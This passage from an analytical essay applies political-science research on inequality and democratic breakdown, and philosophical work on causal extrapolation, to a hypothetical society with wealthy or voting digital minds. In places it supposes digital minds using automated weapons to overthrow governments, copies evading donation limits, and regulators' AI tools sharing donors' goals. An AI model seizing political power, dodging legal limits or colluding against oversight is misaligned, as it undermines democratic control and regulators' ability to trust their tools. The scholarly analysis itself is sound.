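New Zealand is only one case. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every regime change from 1980 to 2000, when dozens of dictatorships became democracies and about twenty democracies broke down. They wanted to know whether these changes usually grew out of conflict between rich and poor over redistribution, as the theories of Boix and of Acemoglu and Robinson assume.

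### How Haggard and Kaufman coded each case

The cases come from two existing datasets. One, by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, classifies every country in every year as either a democracy or a dictatorship. The other is Polity, in which Haggard and Kaufman counted a country as democratic from a score of 6. For each regime change, they reconstructed the decisions that ended the old regime. They attributed a transition to distributive conflict if it met two conditions:

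1. Economically disadvantaged groups, or parties and unions that represented them, mobilised over inequality and threatened the rulers' hold on power.
2. The rising cost of repression appears to have made the rulers compromise or leave. The usual evidence was the order of events, with mass protest first and the rulers' retreat afterwards.

Democratic breakdowns could involve distributive conflict in two ways. In an "elite reaction", elites overthrow a government that is redistributing with the support of the poor, or restrict elections to keep such a government from taking office. In a "populist" breakdown, the challenger appeals to the poor and attacks the elite.

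| | Democracy-or-dictatorship dataset | Polity |
|---|---|---|
| **Transitions to democracy** | 65 | 57 |
| Distributive conflict | 36 (55%) | 33 (58%) |
| Ambiguous cases among these | 17 | 13 |
| **Democratic breakdowns** | 19 | 20 |
| Elite reaction | 4 (21%) | 8 (40%) |
| Populist | 3 (16%) | 2 (10%) |
| No distributive conflict | 12 (63%) | 10 (50%) |

Even the figure of just over half for transitions overstates the support for the theory, because it includes ambiguous cases. In Niger, for example, the protests came mainly from students and a union of 39,000 civil servants, and the poor seem to have played little part. Haggard and Kaufman listed Niger as ambiguous but still counted it as distributive conflict. Without the ambiguous cases, the share falls to 29% in the first dataset. For Polity, they report about 31%, but their tables imply 35% (20 of 57).

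The theory also predicts that the rich will repress the poor rather than concede where inequality is very high. Yet about three quarters of the transitions in the most unequal third of countries, by Gini coefficient, involved distributive conflict.

### What a regression coefficient leaves out

Haggard and Kaufman also ran a regression using a model by the political scientist Christian Houle, but with the Gini coefficient in place of his measure of inequality. They found that unequal democracies were significantly more likely to break down. In the first dataset, the rich overthrew democracy to avoid redistribution in only four breakdowns: Bolivia and Turkey in 1980, Burundi in 1996 and Fiji in 2000. Anyone who saw only the regression might think this explained the result.

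Bolivia fits the theory well. A left-wing candidate, Hernán Siles, won the 1980 election while militant miners' unions were in conflict with conservative politicians and businesses, and a right-wing general seized power that July. In Thailand in 1991, by contrast, a military faction seized power partly because parliament was trying to control the army's budget. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed congress with support from every class. Almost 76% of low-income Peruvians surveyed that year favoured his plan for a new constitution. Some business leaders at first opposed the takeover.

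A regression coefficient averages over all these histories, but the effect of inequality on a society with digital minds would depend on how inequality harms democracy. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that inequality may contribute to poverty and slow growth, which leave a state weak and open to coups. Average income in the 19 countries was only $980 a year when their democracies broke down, and 13 of them had already had a coup in the previous ten years. A society with digital minds would probably be far richer than any today. If inequality endangers democracy mainly by keeping countries poor, the regression would exaggerate the danger to such a society, even if it described the past accurately.

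Haggard and Kaufman's case studies cover only countries where the regime changed, so the 21% is a share of breakdowns, not the risk of one. Four breakdowns would mean an 80% risk if five democracies had elites who were ready to reverse redistribution by force, but only a 2% risk if 200 did. The coding also required judgment. A transition in which rulers gave way before the poor had organised would usually count as free of distributive conflict, even if the rulers feared it.

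### Steel's account of extrapolation

If the mechanism matters more than the average effect, we need a way to judge whether a mechanism would work in a new setting. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed one in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which had caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically test it on people. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains that people exposed to aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, another major cause of the disease.

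Steel's method, comparative process tracing, has three steps, which Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes in a review of the book:

1. **Trace the mechanism in the known case.** In rats, the body converts aflatoxin into other compounds, one of which binds to DNA in the liver and causes mutations.
2. **Find where the new case is likely to differ.** Species often metabolise poisons differently, so metabolism is a good place to look.
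3. **Compare the two cases at those points.** The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not.

Rats were therefore the better guide to humans. Researchers did not have to compare everything about the two species, because a difference matters only if it affects something that makes the causal relation hold. If we want to know whether a substance is toxic, for example, a difference in digestive systems matters (Reiss 2017), but a difference in fur colour would not.

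The method is meant to solve what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result from rats to humans, we have to know that the mechanism works the same way in humans. But if we already know that the poison causes cancer in humans through that mechanism, we no longer need the rat study. Steel answers that partial knowledge can be enough. We don't have to compare the steps where rats and humans are unlikely to differ, and sometimes we can tell from one late step whether the earlier ones differed. If every route from the poison to cancer passes through DNA damage, similar damage in human cells is good evidence that nothing important differed before that point.

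### Tracing a mechanism that includes digital minds

Rau and Stokes explain democratic erosion as a process in which voters who feel left behind elect a leader who attacks the courts. Whether this could happen between humans and digital minds depends partly on who is poor and who can vote. Suppose digital minds are rich, and humans are poorer but still control elections. The later steps would then involve human voters, politicians and judges, whom political scientists can study today. The first step is the most doubtful, because humans may not feel left behind by beings so unlike themselves. If the digital minds were the poor ones and had no vote, they could not elect such a leader.

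This narrows the uncertainty without requiring us to observe a society that doesn't exist. But Khosrowi raises an objection that is especially strong here. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which asks whether a past event caused an effect we have already seen, from predictive extrapolation, which concerns a cause that has not yet occurred. Aflatoxin in humans was an attributive case, since people had eaten it and some had developed cancer. Digital minds are a predictive case, because we can observe how voters react to rich humans but have no reactions to digital wealth to compare with these, at either the beginning or the end of the process.

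Khosrowi also separates three ways in which populations can differ. In the present case, they would be:

- **Amounts.** Digital minds might be much richer than any human elite.
- **Strengths.** The same amount of wealth might produce more or less resentment.
- **Structure.** A step might be missing, such as the election when the poor cannot vote.

Correcting for the amount of wealth helps only if the causal strengths and structure are the same in both cases. Khosrowi suggests that qualitative evidence may help where statistics cannot. For digital minds, laws would be one source of such evidence, since they determine who can vote and donate. Even so, his objection means that any conclusion must be conditional, for example on digital minds being able to donate to candidates or on humans resenting digital minds' wealth.

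### Three arguments about AI and democracy

Several writers have applied research on democracy to AI, but they consider only inequality among humans. Boix (2021) applies his earlier theory to AI in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. He expects AI to help protect democracy by making rich countries richer and digital assets easier to move abroad, but also to widen the divide between owners and workers. He thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries, partly because politicians who ignore people harmed by automation will lose elections.

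Boix's main evidence is a record of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half occurred in countries with an income per head below $2,500, in 1996 dollars, and none in countries above $10,000. Boix considers the objection that rich countries may have been safe because they were also fairly equal. He replies that they have largely eliminated the poverty that used to cause revolutions, and he cites later research in which inequality did not threaten democracy in rich countries. His reply is reasonable for moderate increases in inequality, but no country in the record was both rich and nearly as unequal as a fully automated economy might be. The record also covers only breakdowns, so it doesn't show that rich countries are safe from the kind of erosion that Rau and Stokes found in the United States.

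Bell and Korinek (2024) are more worried. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, which summarises their earlier *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), they argue that inequality increases elite influence, corruption and populism, which weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. A sudden loss of jobs to AI could set off this loop and leave society permanently more unequal.

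The danger of the loop depends on how much further inequality each increase in inequality causes. If each additional Gini point eventually causes k more points, an initial increase grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k). An initial increase of 2 points would become 2.5 points if k were 0.2, but 20 points if k were 0.9.

Earlier estimates allow a very rough guess at k among humans. Starting from the American level of inequality, ten more Gini points raise the predicted risk of erosion by about 7 percentage points in Rau and Stokes's simplest equation. Acemoglu and colleagues associate a lasting transition to democracy with a Gini coefficient about 3 points lower. If erosion undid all of that reduction, the expected increase in the Gini coefficient would be 0.07 × 3, or about 0.2 points. Dividing by the initial ten points gives a k of about 0.02, which would hardly amplify a shock. This assumes both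 associations are causal and leaves out elite influence that stops short of erosion, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be negative, since Morales and Correa reduced inequality while weakening democracy.

The loop between inequality and political power might be much stronger with digital minds, because whoever gained control of the legislature could widen the gap at once by changing the law on ownership. Bell and Korinek's argument may therefore matter more for inequality between humans and digital minds than for the human inequality they wrote about.

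In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the historical literature and attributes elites' acceptance of democracy to growing equality and the need for mass armies and educated workers. European states, for example, passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments had to persuade citizens to fight. AI could remove these reasons by replacing both soldiers and workers. Elites might then see elections as a burden with no benefit, although they might still provide services to keep the population content, as the Gulf monarchies do.

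The review contains no new data, and von Knebel acknowledges that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalise. He also relies on the theories that Haggard and Kaufman tested, which at best fit just over half of the transitions in the period they studied. The evidence on inequality also conflicts. Haggard and Kaufman report that a 2010 study by Ansell and Samuels found that transitions to democracy became more likely as income inequality rose. Still, von Knebel draws attention to whether the powerful need everyone else, which a Gini coefficient cannot measure.

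Von Knebel and Boix use the same theory but disagree about how mobile digital wealth will be. Von Knebel considers the possibility that data and computing power will resemble oil, which governments can easily tax and which is associated with dictatorship. Both could be right about different assets, but if most of the wealth is in data centres, Boix is too optimistic.

### Four candidate lessons

None of these arguments includes digital minds as owners or voters. To extend them, we have to state what must be true of digital minds for each lesson to hold.

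| Lesson from human politics | What must be true of digital minds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth can be turned into political influence | They can spend money and want something from government | Survives |
| The rich resist democracy when it threatens their assets | They value their wealth, expect voters to take it and have no cheaper protection | Survives conditionally |
| Groups are safer when others depend on them | Others need their willing cooperation and cannot force or replace them | Fails as a general rule |
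| Legal limits on converting wealth into power matter | Regulators can identify who is spending and remain independent of them | Survives conditionally |

### Wealth and influence

The evidence from lobbying and *Citizens United* shows that money can affect laws and elections even when the spender is a corporation. Boix reports that labour unions and the richest 0.01% of American households gave roughly equal amounts to federal campaigns in the 1980s and early 1990s, but by 2012 the households gave four times as much as the unions. He also cites Larry Bartels's finding that the views of members of Congress were closer to those of their wealthy constituents than to those of the poor. This doesn't prove that donations changed anyone's views, since many members of Congress are wealthy themselves.

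This lesson would apply only if a digital mind had access to money and a reason to care about policy, such as an interest in the price of electricity or the law on copying. The money could go to the same human candidates and lobbyists as today. We can already observe this step, which matters most, so the lesson still holds.

If digital minds received 99.99% of income and humans 0.01%, and both spent the same fraction of it on politics, digital minds would spend 9,999 times as much as humans. They wouldn't necessarily have 9,999 times the influence, because voters can watch only so many advertisements. Even a digital mind that owned nothing might have considerable influence, for example by advising a minister.

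### Threats to the assets of the rich

In Bolivia and Burundi, elites used force to protect their position. But Haggard and Kaufman also describe elites who preferred democracy. In Mexico, business leaders supported an opposition party that wanted less redistribution than the ruling party did. In Chile, the outgoing military government accepted elections after securing reserved seats in the Senate and a council through which the armed forces could veto policy. Elites seem most likely to resist democracy when voters threaten elites' wealth and elites have no other way to protect it.

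Digital minds might not meet these conditions. Some might care little about wealth, and others might be designed to respect election results. Those that wanted to protect their wealth might find it easier to move it abroad, or to obtain guarantees like Chile's, than to overthrow a government. To overthrow one, they would also need the means to use force, which in Haggard and Kaufman's cases usually meant an army willing to act for the elite. Digital minds might instead control automated weapons, which von Knebel expects to make rulers less dependent on human soldiers.

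The lesson is easier to apply if humans are the rich group. In Burundi, a Tutsi minority of about 15% had long controlled the army and the economy. After the Hutu majority won power through elections, a Tutsi-led coup took it back in 1996. Humans who owned nearly everything would be in a similar position if a much larger population of digital minds gained the vote. We would not need to know what digital minds wanted to apply the lesson, since human owners might resist simply because they expected to lose their property. But the conflict in Burundi also had a long history of ethnic violence, so fear of losing property cannot explain all of it.

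### Being needed by others

Trott retells an example that Steel took from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first everyone benefited, including poor villagers who worked in the fields. But the second crop required a quick harvest, and landowners found renting machines better than hiring labourers. Wages fell, and the poor lost protections that no law had guaranteed, as landowners stopped giving the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that had secured them workers.

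The example supports von Knebel's worry about AI, but a group isn't generally safe just because others need it. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, and they responded with patrols, whippings and laws against teaching enslaved people to read. Dependence gave them a reason to keep the workers alive, but also a reason to stop them from leaving. The Malaysian labourers had more protection because landowners needed them to come back willingly the next season.

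Digital minds could be in an even weaker position than enslaved people. If a digital worker refused a task, its owner might restore an earlier copy or alter it until it agreed. Humans could depend on digital minds for all their food and electricity without having any reason to treat them well. So the lesson that depending on workers gives people a reason to treat them well fails as a general rule, most clearly for digital minds.

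A narrower version may hold, namely that groups are safer when others need their willing cooperation. Humans would have this protection as long as digital minds needed them to repair power lines, manufacture chips or grant legal permissions, and could not force them to. They might lose it quickly once machines could do the same work, as happened in the village. Digital minds would have it only if nobody could alter them without their consent, which a law might guarantee.

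### Limits on what money can buy

Boix proposes limits on corporate campaign donations, and Bell and Korinek propose public funding of campaigns and restrictions on moving between government and industry. These proposals don't show that such measures work. *Citizens United* provides better evidence, because Republicans made gains after the ruling, which suggests that the state bans it ended had made a difference.

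Rules do not always have the effect their makers intend. Before Turkey's 1983 election, the military vetoed most of the new parties, but an opposition party it had approved won anyway. Rules also depend on enforcement. In Nigeria's election that year, all parties used corruption and intimidation, and the army took power soon afterwards.

The most obvious difficulty with digital minds is that they can be copied. If each donor may give at most $1,000, a million copies with the same goals could legally give $1 billion. A limit on the total that each candidate may receive or spend would avoid this, because it doesn't depend on the number of donors. Boix also mentions a plan by Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres, in which every citizen receives a fixed sum to give to candidates and private donations go through a blind trust, so that candidates cannot tell who gave what. If copies counted as citizens,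 each would receive its own sum, and the problem would return. The trust might not hide much either, because if one side had 99.99% of the money, candidates could easily guess where a very large donation came from.

Such limits would therefore have to cover copies as well as money. A law could treat copies with common goals as one donor, but regulators would need a way to identify those copies. Regulators would also have to be independent of the donors they were investigating, which would be difficult if the AI systems they used to trace donations shared the donors' goals.
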